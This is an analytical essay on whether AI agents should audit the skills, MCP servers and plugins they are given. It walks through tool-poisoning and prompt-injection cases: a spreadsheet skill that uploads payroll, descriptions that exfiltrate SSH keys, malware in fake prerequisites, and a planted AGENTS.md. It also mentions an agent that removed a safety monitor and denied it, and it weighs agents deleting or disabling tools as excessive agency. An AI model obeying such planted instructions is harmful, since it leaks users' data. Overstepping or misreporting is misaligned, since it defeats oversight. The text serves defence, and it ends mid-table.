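# Should AI agents audit and distrust the tools they are given?

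## What an agent is given, and what auditing it would mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, search the web or query a database. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, sort documents and do office chores. They seldom write all the tools themselves, and many of the ready-made ones they install come from strangers. Some of these tools have faults, and some are malicious. People are usually advised to inspect tools before installing them. An agent can also read code and instructions, and it is the one using the tools, so there is a case for having it inspect them, report what seems wrong and perhaps refuse to continue.

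### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, known as the harness or scaffolding, supplies its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and monitoring. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and cites a mobile-app programming benchmark on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

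*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions, the folder the agent is working in and, last, the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to call a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt as text, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call.

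The model's only information about a tool is text. Before a call, it has the tool's entry in the list, which gives a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts. Afterwards, it also has the output. One of Bolin's sample entries is for a weather tool named "get-forecast" with the description "Get weather alerts for a US state". The entry doesn't show whether the program returns forecasts or alerts.

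The harness can also stop a call. Its permission rules allow some actions, refer others to the user and forbid the rest, while a sandbox limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Gertler and colleagues point out that the model sees written guidance but nothing enforces it, and that a check that must happen every time cannot be left to the model's discretion.

### What other people supply

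Some tools come with the harness. Many others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The harness asks the server for its list of tools, gives the model their descriptions, and passes the model's calls back to the server. Under the protocol's specification, the list may change over time, and a human should always be able to deny a call. The server may run on the user's own machine or on somebody else's. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, so an MCP server has to provide its own guardrails.

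A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a procedure. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. Microsoft describes the same format for its developers in *Agent Skills*. Public catalogues called skill hubs distribute skills, and one of them, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files.

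Plugins bundle such parts. A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points. Installing one plugin also installs any others it depends on. Some configuration files hold standing instructions for the model, while others set which servers the harness starts, which plugins it enables and what it permits. A monitor watches the agent at work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a version in which a separate model checks tool calls before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and probes scan what tools return for hidden instructions.

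| Component | Who usually puts it there | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | The harness's developer, or the company serving the model | Name, description, arguments, results |
| MCP server | The user, a project's collaborators, an organisation, or a plugin's author | The same for each tool on offer, but not the server's code |
| Skill | The user, an organisation, a plugin's author, or whoever wrote the project folder | Name and description at the start, full instructions on use, and the output of any script |
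| Plugin | The user, or an organisation for its members | Whatever its skills and servers put into the prompt |
| Configuration file | The user, a project's collaborators, or an organisation | Standing instructions; settings only if the model opens the file |
| Monitor | The harness's developer; an organisation may be able to turn it off | A block or a warning, but not the monitor's workings |

The user may have chosen few of these. An organisation can install plugins that its members cannot remove. A project's settings can enable a plugin for every collaborator, though each still has to run the install command. A newly downloaded project can contain skills, so the Agent Skills standard suggests loading them only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Anthropic also warns that a project's MCP configuration does not list every server a session can load.

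Agent developers use the word "principal" for a party whose instructions the agent should follow. Anthropic names three for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. OpenAI lists similar principals and uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts among them. A stranger who wrote a skill is on neither list, although the skill's instructions end up in the same prompt as the user's.

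### A spreadsheet skill with one step too many

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a skill for summarising CSV files, which are plain-text spreadsheets. The skill's final instruction is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

Suppose a bookkeeper has installed this skill and asks an agent to summarise the month's payroll. At first, the only parts of the skill in the prompt are its name and description, about a hundred tokens. Gemini CLI's *Agent Skill best practices*, the guide for Google's command-line agent, calls the description "the only information the model has before activation". The request matches the description, so the model calls a shell command that prints the skill's main file, SKILL.md. The file includes the upload step in plain English, between sensible instructions.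 If the model follows them all, it will read the payroll, compute the totals and then request a command that sends everyone's salary details to a stranger, even if the skill's folder contains no malicious code.

The attacker could hide the upload better by moving it into a script and leaving only an instruction in SKILL.md to run the validation script. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation says that when Claude runs a bundled script, only the output enters the prompt, not the code, and gives "Validation passed" as an example. If the attacker's script printed only that, the model would see no sign of the upload. The model could read the script first, with the same kind of command that printed SKILL.md, but the format is designed to make this unnecessary because reading code uses tokens.

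To audit a component is to inspect its code, text, settings or behaviour and judge whether it is safe to use. For skills, Anthropic recommends reviewing every file in the folder and looking for unexpected network calls, odd patterns of file access and operations that do not match the stated purpose. The payroll upload is suspicious because it is an unexpected network call and does not match the stated purpose. But this advice is for the person installing the skill, and people do not reliably follow such advice. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for Red Hat's developer site, observes that most developers run the install command "without reading a single line of source code". Vendors do only some of the checking that users skip. Anthropic reviews MCP connectors against its criteria before listing them in its directory, but does not security-audit any MCP server.

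Agents already perform audits on request. One of the detectors that Yang and colleagues studied, skill-vetter, is itself a skill. It has a coding agent check where a candidate skill came from, read every file for warning signs such as credential access or disguised code, and assess whether the permissions the skill requests fit its purpose. The agent then writes a report with a risk level and a verdict. A person has asked for this audit and is waiting for the result. The bookkeeper asked for a summary, so any inspection would be the agent's own idea.

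### Five responses

"Distrust" could mean several things for the bookkeeper's agent. The agent could run the skill as written, including the upload. If the skill is harmless, this is what everyone wants, and it is the fastest option.

Before going further, the agent could open the scripts, find out what it can about the address, and ask why a summary should need an outside server. This inspection takes time and tokens, and the agent still has to decide what to do afterward.

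The agent could flag the step by telling a principal what it suspects and citing the instruction, the address and the salaries as evidence. The bookkeeper may know something the agent doesn't, perhaps that the address belongs to the firm's own payroll checker and the upload is routine. Anthropic notes the same ambiguity in programming, where sending code to a repository can be ordinary work or a leak depending on whose repository it is. If the agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to read the flag until morning.

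An agent can refuse all or part of the task. It might skip the upload and finish the summary, set the skill aside and summarise the file without it, or stop work altogether. If it skips the upload without telling anyone, this month's payroll is safe, but the skill stays installed and the next agent may follow it.

Finally, the agent could act against the skill. It could delete the folder, rewrite SKILL.md, disable the plugin that carried it for the whole team, or probe the server the skill connects to. Refusing only withholds the agent's own action, but deleting the folder changes something that belongs to other people and that nobody asked the agent to touch. Security specialists would class this as excessive agency, the use of more capability, permission or independence than the task calls for.

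### The case for auditing

The argument that agents should audit their tools, and distrust some of them, rests on six premises.

1. Being handed a tool does not settle whether to trust it. The bookkeeper wanted summaries and installed something that promised them. The premise is that this falls short of vouching for every line in the folder. Much current software works on the opposite assumption: in a post on how tools describe themselves, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that most client programs treat installation itself as the signal of trust.

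2. Attackers compromise tools often enough, or harmfully enough, to matter. A compromised tool is one that someone has made, or altered, to act against the people the agent works for, whether through a poisoned description, a script or an instruction like the upload step. Frequent petty theft would satisfy the premise, and so would a rare disaster.

3. Agents can tell. This takes two abilities. An agent has to notice the upload step while it is busy with payroll totals and nobody has mentioned security, and once it looks closely it has to judge correctly what the step or the script does.

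4. Their checking catches what other checks miss. Other defences stand between the skill and the payroll. ClawHub, a large public hub, runs three automated detectors on the skills it lists. A monitor may block the upload. The sandbox may make it impossible: a skill running through Anthropic's programming interface has no network access, whereas the same skill in Claude Code can reach whatever the user's computer can reach. An audit by the agent has to add something to these, and what the agent has that a hub's scanner lacks is the bookkeeper's request.

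5. False alarms cost less than the harm prevented. Plenty of honest skills upload files, read passwords and install software, because their jobs require it. Each time an agent stops over one of them, somebody loses time or goes without the work, and somebody may learn to ignore the next warning.

6. Suspicion does not take agents beyond their authority. An agent that has decided, rightly or wrongly, that a skill is malicious still keeps to what its principals have allowed. It tells the bookkeeper or declines the step, and leaves the folder, the team's settings and the stranger's server alone.

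How much each premise matters depends on the agent's response. A mistaken flag takes a minute of the bookkeeper's time, while a mistaken refusal can leave the bookkeeper without the month's summary, so the case for refusing depends far more on the claim about false alarms. Authority becomes the main issue when the agent acts against the skill. Part of the case may also hold even if one premise fails. If agents turned out to judge skills well when asked but notice little unprompted, it would make sense for principals to order audits before installation, as users of skill-vetter do, and an agent in the middle of a payroll summary would not need to be habitually suspicious.

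## Trusting a tool's code, its answers and its instructions

The first premise in the case for auditing is that being given a tool is not enough reason to trust it. An agent can trust a tool's code, its answers or its instructions. Trusting the code means running the program on the assumption that it does what is described and nothing more. Trusting the answers means accepting the tool's output as true, and trusting the instructions means treating text from the tool as commands to follow. The bookkeeper's spreadsheet skill can be trustworthy in any two of these ways and not in the third.

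### One skill, three possible faults

In the version where the upload is hidden in a script, the written steps in SKILL.md are sensible, nothing the agent reads is false, and the bookkeeper gets the right total. The agent's one mistake is to assume that the code does nothing beyond its description.

An honest skill might convert foreign salaries using a table of exchange rates in its own folder, as its description states. If the author last updated the table two years ago, the payroll total will be wrong, even though the code does what the author promised, the instructions are harmless and no data leaves the computer. Someone who inspected the skill only for malice would pass it, because there is no attacker.

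In the original example from Yang and colleagues, the code can be harmless and the totals correct. The fault is one English sentence instructing the agent to upload the file. Reading that sentence would do no harm if the agent took it only as information that the skill's author wants the file sent to a certain address.

A good result on one count is therefore weak evidence about the others. A correct total is no evidence that the salaries stayed on the computer. A sandbox with no network access stops both versions of the upload but doesn't correct the old exchange rates. Recalculating the payroll by hand reveals the old rates but doesn't detect either version of the upload.

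### Rules about obeying tools

OpenAI and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have both published rules about tools, and the most developed ones concern instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and a layer of weak defaults. The lowest level, "No Authority", includes everything that tools return. A model must treat any instructions at this level "as information rather than instructions to follow". In one of the document's examples, a web page contains a request for language models to include a certain link in their replies, and the correct response leaves the link out.

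A flat ban on following a tool's instructions doesn't work for skills, because a skill is a set of instructions and is useless to an agent that won't follow them. OpenAI deals with this by letting principals delegate authority, which they can do implicitly. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. Principals can also delegate only some of their authority. In another example, a developer tells a shop's customer-service model to follow a customer's written preferences on style but ignore any that affect substance. The preferences call for a thank-you line and any shipping discount the customer requests, so the model should add the thank-you line but still charge for shipping.

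Often nobody has explicitly delegated authority to a tool's instructions. OpenAI advises that the model should then ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. It should also consider where the text came from. It should trust an instruction file in the current project folder more than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and it should not trust instructions on a random web page at all.

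These rules give a fairly clear answer in the payroll case. SKILL.md reaches the model as the output of a shell command, so it has no authority of its own, but the bookkeeper gave it some by installing the skill and asking for a summary. The bookkeeper clearly intended the steps for adding up columns, and they carry little risk. The upload might also be intended, but it could expose everyone's salary. The agent should therefore ask the bookkeeper before uploading, and can work on the totals while it waits.

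OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". One difference is relevant to tools. The 2025 text mentioned malicious third parties as one way a model could end up pursuing the wrong goal, while the new text makes third-party manipulation one of its three main categories of risk.

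Tool descriptions are a weak spot in this scheme. In the 2025 document, the list of available tools and their documentation arrives in a system or developer message, and both outrank the user. The section on untrusted data covers tool outputs, attachments and quoted text but does not mention descriptions. If a harness pastes a stranger's description into the developer message as plain text, then on a literal reading the stranger has the developer's authority. OpenAI's fallback is that when developers include untrusted text without marking it, the model should try to work out where that text begins and ends and treat it as quoted. This only helps if the model realises that somebody else wrote the description.

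Under the 2025 revisions of the Model Context Protocol specification, descriptions of a tool's behaviour are untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". The rule is addressed to developers of client programs and includes no test for which servers count as trusted. Most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so the exception can cover nearly every server an agent will use.

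### Rules about code and answers

Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on code, a model should judge how far it can trust a tool, and whoever or whatever is at the other end of the call, before calling it. The company adds that even a reputable tool can be risky to call if the destination seems unreliable or requests information the task doesn't need. In one example, which is close to the payroll case, a user asking about a tax credit gives an income and a social security number, and the model finds a page recommending a web address with both numbers built into it. The model should keep looking for a legitimate source.

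An agent can apply that rule to an upload step written out in SKILL.md, where it can see both the address and the salaries. When the upload is in the hidden script, the agent has much less information. The rule doesn't tell a model to read source code, how much reading would be enough, or what to do about a remote server whose code it can't open. OpenAI recommends that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge its trustworthiness. Beyond that, the model has to use its own judgment. This is consistent with the reason OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives for the 2026 revision, which is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

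In 2025, the rule on tool trustworthiness was in a section on side effects that neither users nor developers could override. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved that section down to the user level in the new version, where a user can explicitly waive its rules, including this one. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

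The MCP specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires the client program to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them. This is sensible, but consent gives limited protection against a hidden upload when the user knows no more about the script than the agent does.

The rules on whether a tool's answers are true are even less detailed. The 2026 Model Spec has a new section on context, which also covers the results of tool calls, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. The model should weigh how useful such material is against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details on an invoice have changed.

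The invoice example shows a limit of the rule on authority. Treating a tool's output as information keeps an agent from obeying commands in it, but not from believing false claims. A changed account number is a claim about where the money should go, not a command, so an agent that believed the output without obeying any commands in it would still pay a thief.

The old exchange rates would be harder to catch than the new bank details, because they haven't changed since the last run and don't look ambiguous. The MCP specification's advice to "validate tool results" before they reach the model might not help either, because a client program could check that the total is a number in the right format and still pass along the wrong number.

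Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a rival to OpenAI's rulebook, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026. THE Journal (2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That priority applies once something has gone wrong. If the harness blocks the payroll upload and SKILL.md presents the upload as essential, the agent should leave the step undone and not look for another way to send the file. Ranking human control first doesn't determine whether the agent should trust the skill in the first place.

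All of these statements describe what companies want. Constantin notes that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new document, and that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Only experiments can show how often agents accept wrong output in practice.

### The delegation argument

The main argument against the premise is that somebody chose the tool. The bookkeeper installed the skill, or the firm did, and an agent that second-guesses the choice is substituting its own judgment for theirs. Spelled out, with "operator" standing for whoever supplied the tool, the argument goes like this:

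1. The operator has the authority to decide which tools the agent uses.
2. By supplying this tool, the operator decided that the agent should use it.
3. The operator knew enough about the tool for that decision to cover what it does.
4. The agent is no better placed than the operator to judge the tool.
5. So the agent should use the tool as supplied.

The claim about authority is sound. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises OpenAI's position as letting developers direct their applications within the company's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. An agent that removed tools from its list on a hunch would be making a decision that belongs to someone else.

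Supplying a tool is not always a decision to have it used. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec leaves it to the model to determine "which tool(s) (if any) are appropriate" for a task. It also describes how a user and an agent might agree on and record the limits of a task, including a list of allowed tools. The agent may use the tools on such a list but doesn't have to use all of them. Sometimes nobody chose the tool at all, as when installing one plugin also installs others.

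The main difficulty is how much the operator knew about the tool. Kapner observed that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code, so the fact that a tool is installed is weak evidence that anyone read its code. Let *r* be the share of installers who read a skill before installing it, and *c* the share of malicious skills that a reader recognises and rejects. If readers never reject a harmless skill, then learning that someone chose to install a skill multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 1 − *rc*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of candidate skills are malicious and that readers catch 80% of the malicious skills they read. If 10% of installers read the code, about 0.92% of installed skills are malicious. If 90% read it, the figure falls to about 0.28%. Installation is therefore some evidence of safety when a security team reads everything, but almost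 none when a hurried individual installs the skill, and the agent often can't tell which of the two it is relying on.

Even a careful review of a tool can become outdated. Wes (2026), in *The dangerous part of the AI tool is who gets to edit*, points out that a tool's description can influence what data the model sends and where, so if the description changes after review, the operator's approval applies to text the operator never saw. OpenAI notes that an attacker may likewise have corrupted a web page since the user last checked it. In its worked example, a user explicitly tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should report this and ask for confirmation before changing anything. The user's delegation, though explicit, doesn't extend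 to steps that contradict the purpose the user had in mind.

The claim that the agent is no better placed to judge is stronger. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or "what safeguards exist outside the model". The address in the skill may be the firm's own, or the firm's network may already block it. An agent that refuses because of one odd line could easily be wrong for reasons it can't see. But the agent has read that line, and the bookkeeper very likely hasn't. Since each has information the other lacks, the agent has good reason to ask the bookkeeper.

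OpenAI warns that if agents constantly ask users to confirm trivial steps, users could learn to approve everything automatically. So the case for asking is strongest when the doubtful step is both serious and unusual, as the upload is.

The delegation argument is still right that the bookkeeper makes the final decision. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, cautions against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the bookkeeper reads the agent's flag, recognises the address and says to go ahead, the agent has permission for that specific upload and no longer has most of its reason to hold back. Until then, having the skill gives the agent permission to use it and, depending on who installed it, a little evidence that it is safe. That is enough for the agent to continue with the totals but not to decide whether to upload the data, so the premise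 still holds.

### Whether trust needs a reason

An agent running payroll has to take some things on trust, because it would never finish if it verified every exchange rate and every line of every script. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether people need a reason to trust what others tell them.

David Hume argued in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and that we should believe them only as far as that experience supports. On this view, an agent should trust a tool's answers according to the tool's record. It could test a tool that adds up figures on a small file whose total it already knows, and rely on the tool more as the number of correct answers grows. If a tool had no record, the agent would have to judge it by how similar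 tools from similar sources have behaved.

Thomas Reid disagreed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and he called the inclination to believe the principle of credulity. If belief in testimony came from experience, he reasoned, small children would be the most sceptical people, but they are the most trusting. He added that if we believed nothing until we had examined it, most of us could not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part" of what we hear. A follower of Reid would have the agent accept the payroll total unless something counts against it.

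C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), objected to Hume that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports to know that reports are usually true. Most of what we count as common experience came to us from other people, so using it to justify trust in testimony is circular. Agents have a similar difficulty. An agent needs a file-reading tool to inspect a script and a search tool to find out who owns an address, so it has to start by relying on some tools it hasn't verified. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), argued against Reid that a standing right to believe whatever one hears, without watching the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, amounts to a licence to be gullible.

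Reid's position weakens more than Hume's when applied to tools, because half of it was the claim that people are inclined to tell the truth, and a program has no such inclination. A program's output is only as reliable as its author was careful and honest, and the authors on a public skill hub include attackers. Reid's principle of credulity also covers only belief. Someone who accepts a stranger's directions to the station has no similar reason to let the stranger hold their wallet or tell them how to spend their money. So even if Reid is right about testimony, his argument supports trusting a tool's answers by default, but not running unknown code or obeying unknown instructions.

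OpenAI's rules similarly give the benefit of the doubt to users but not to tool output. The first Model Spec, excerpted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included a default to "assume best intentions from the user or developer", and the 2025 version also tells the model to assume that users mean well. Instructions in tool output have only the authority that a principal gives them.

Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued in the paper *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication could not have lasted if listeners had no defence against speakers who gain by deceiving them. They compare this defence to the way pedestrians on a busy street keep a low level of attention on the crowd, without studying everyone, and look harder when someone moves oddly. Such vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. It applies both to the source, which may be incompetent or ill-disposed,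 and to the content, which may not fit with what the listener already believes.

For an agent, this would mean checking everything quickly and very little thoroughly. An agent that pays attention to content might notice the old exchange rates, if they differ enough from what the model already knows about currencies. It should notice the written upload step, since a summary has no obvious need for an outside server. Similarly, in OpenAI's invoice example, routine payments go through, but a changed account number prompts a question. How strong a cue should be before the agent interrupts anyone depends on how much trouble false alarms cause.

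Vigilance also requires people to understand a statement without accepting it, and some psychologists have doubted that they can. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1990, participants read statements about invented words and then learned whether each was true or false. When they were distracted just then, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert took this as evidence that people initially believe what they read and need effort to reject it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues replied that the statements meant nothing to the participants, who had no reason to be on guard, and that the effect disappears when a statement's falsehood would matter to the reader. An agent faces a similar problem whenever it inspects a skill, because reading the text puts it in the prompt, where a malicious instruction can affect the agent's behavior. Rules that deny authority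 to tool output are an attempt to train models to read such instructions without following them.

Even a perfectly vigilant agent would find nothing suspicious in "Validation passed", because the message fits the task and contradicts nothing the agent knows. To guard against the hidden script, the agent would have to inspect the tool's code without any sign that it should, or depend on a sandbox to stop the file from being sent out.

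## How tools come to be compromised, and how often

The second premise in the case for auditing is that attackers compromise tools often enough, or harmfully enough, to matter. Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in a thousand to about one in six. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

### What makes a tool compromised

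To test detectors, Yang and colleagues, whose example supplied the payroll skill's upload step, first classified skills by intent (whether the author designed the skill to compromise its user) and harm (whether its behaviour could cause damage). A skill designed to compromise its user is malicious even if it cannot do damage, so the payroll upload would still count after the attacker's server went offline. A skill is suspicious if nobody can reliably determine the intent, for instance because it contains unexplained hidden instructions. Harm affects the label only when the intent is legitimate. A well-meant skill is risky if it could cause damage and benign if it shows no sign of that.

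The compromised tools of the premise are the ones this scheme calls malicious. The skill with the old exchange rates only has a bug.

A vulnerability is a weakness that a third party could exploit. Yang and colleagues found skills that have an agent follow comments on proposed code changes. Their authors meant no harm, but anyone who can comment can influence the agent. Vulnerabilities are much more common than attacks. An earlier survey that Yang and colleagues cite found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills.

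Other legitimate tools need a lot of access. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the danger of a skill opening files, running commands or contacting servers depends on what the skill is for.

An agent can read a skill but can't observe its author's intent, so it should probably label the payroll upload "suspicious" until the bookkeeper has looked at the address.

### Ways of compromising a tool

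Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on the coding agent Cursor. The demonstration used an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and a settings file that often holds passwords for other servers. It then told the model to send both in an extra argument without telling the user. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog box didn't show the key.

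The agent therefore saw the whole attack while the user saw almost none of it, which somewhat supports having the agent do the checking. This was a laboratory test, so nobody lost anything. In a second test, the description of the adding tool contained false instructions about a trusted email tool, and the agent sent all the user's mail to the attacker's address. An attacker's tool can therefore cause harm even if the agent never calls it.

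The best-documented malicious skills come from ClawHub, the public hub for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on the hub at the start of February, which found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

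These skills had professional-looking documentation, with a prerequisites section listing a small helper program that the user or agent supposedly had to download first. The program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The security company Trend Micro analysed a variant that also took files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Koi lists what the malware can steal but gives no number of victims.

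Most attackers on ClawHub seem to have used a fake prerequisite, a plausible request to install something, so the skill's folder itself may contain no malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them use this trick. Other attackers hid code in the folder. Koi found two prediction-market skills with what looked like working search functions, but a line deep in the script gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran an ordinary search. As with the payroll skill's hidden script, an agent that read only the instructions would miss it.

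Koi wrote its blog post in the voice of its OpenClaw agent, which supposedly began the audit by asking who was vetting the skills it installed. That makes the post weak evidence that agents become suspicious unprompted.

Attackers can also publish something harmless and change it later. On 2 July 2026, someone copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, skills.sh, a catalogue owned by the cloud company Vercel, was counting installs of the copied skills, which were still clean. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker added a setup guide to the skills on 11 July. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported version of Paperclip and included a step that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

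The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills in the family didn't contain the guide's command but referred the agent to another skill that led to it. A reviewer could therefore have read one main file, even after 11 July, and found nothing wrong. Someone who checked every skill file on 10 July would have been right to pass them all, but that result would have been out of date a day later.

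The attacker's program checked up to 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent off whatever it found. Zenity Labs saw it do this on test machines but doesn't know how many people had secrets stolen. The same attacker twice uploaded malware to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where other researchers spotted it within two hours. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that anyone who installed them still has to delete them by hand.

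Some attacks don't require the user to install anything. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack through AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex and other coding agents read when they start work in a folder. A customer's agent had started in the Downloads folder, where somebody had planted such a file. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), an article from VPNLab, describes it as 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines. A step near the end instructed the agent to install a package, supposedly to set up tools before the user's task. The agent tried to install the package, which was known malware, but Forever's monitoring software blocked the attempt before any code ran.

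*Forever* showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder under any name without the user clicking anything. In the paper's own tests, the attack worked on both Codex and Claude Code, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

OpenAI's advice to trust a project folder's instruction file over a stray file in the downloads folder does not help in this case, because the downloads folder was the project folder. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, recommends never starting an agent in the downloads folder and treating instruction files like code one is about to run.

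In some attacks, the agent may never read the dangerous content. Google Cloud describes a supposed coding challenge that contains a malicious configuration file. When someone opens the folder, the code editor processes the file, which leads to a download of hidden code. Attackers can also take over a legitimate package that many programs already depend on, as they did with LiteLLM.

### How many skills are malicious

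Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made one of the more careful counts in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest, two catalogues that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the written instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what it did. Two researchers then examined the 762 skills whose behaviour called for a closer look and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. A single attacker, who impersonated well-known brands, had published more than half of the malicious skills.

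Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound. They never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each test lasted at most 60 seconds. They reviewed a sample of 413 candidates that had passed the test and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, the full set of 4,130 such candidates would include about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within the minute, so the test couldn't show what those skills would do.

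The count may also be too high. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills by their own standard of intent and harm, and judged 95 to be malicious, 34 benign, and 28 risky or suspicious. Counting only the 95 lowers the rate to just under 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for confidence in labelling the 157 skills malicious, but both are weak evidence. The first was that their method scored 99.6% precision on a test set of 300 skills, meaning that almost everything it marked as malicious was also labelled malicious in the test set. But the researchers had labelled that set themselves, and by Yang and colleagues' labels, only about 61% of the 157 were malicious. The second was that catalogue operators removed all 157 skills after learning about them, but operators have little reason to keep an obscure skill that security researchers have complained about.

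The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. Liu and colleagues' list of malicious behaviours includes running code from outside sources and having functions that the description doesn't mention. A careless developer can easily do both. Liu and colleagues also required signs of deliberate abuse, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about what the developer intended.

In the 157 skills, Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the individual problems in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code, which still gives a rough idea of where an agent would have to look. If the same is true of the skills that really were malicious, an agent reads most of the incriminating text during normal use of the skill.

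Wang and colleagues ran their own detector on a wider set of 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned, were malicious.

Estimates for ClawHub are much higher. The 341 malicious skills Koi found made up 12% of the hub. By 16 February, two weeks later, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700, or just under 8%. The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

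The largest of these totals, 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. Reports sometimes give it as about 20% of the hub's listings, but the number and the percentage seem to come from different counts. Antiy counted every malicious skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including deleted ones, and 3,498 skills of all kinds remained when it published. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, gives "roughly 20% of the registry" for a count of just over 800 and credits the figure to Cisco. Koi also counted a little over 800, but the hub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so Koi's percentage was less than half as large.

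| Count | Where and when | Malicious | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
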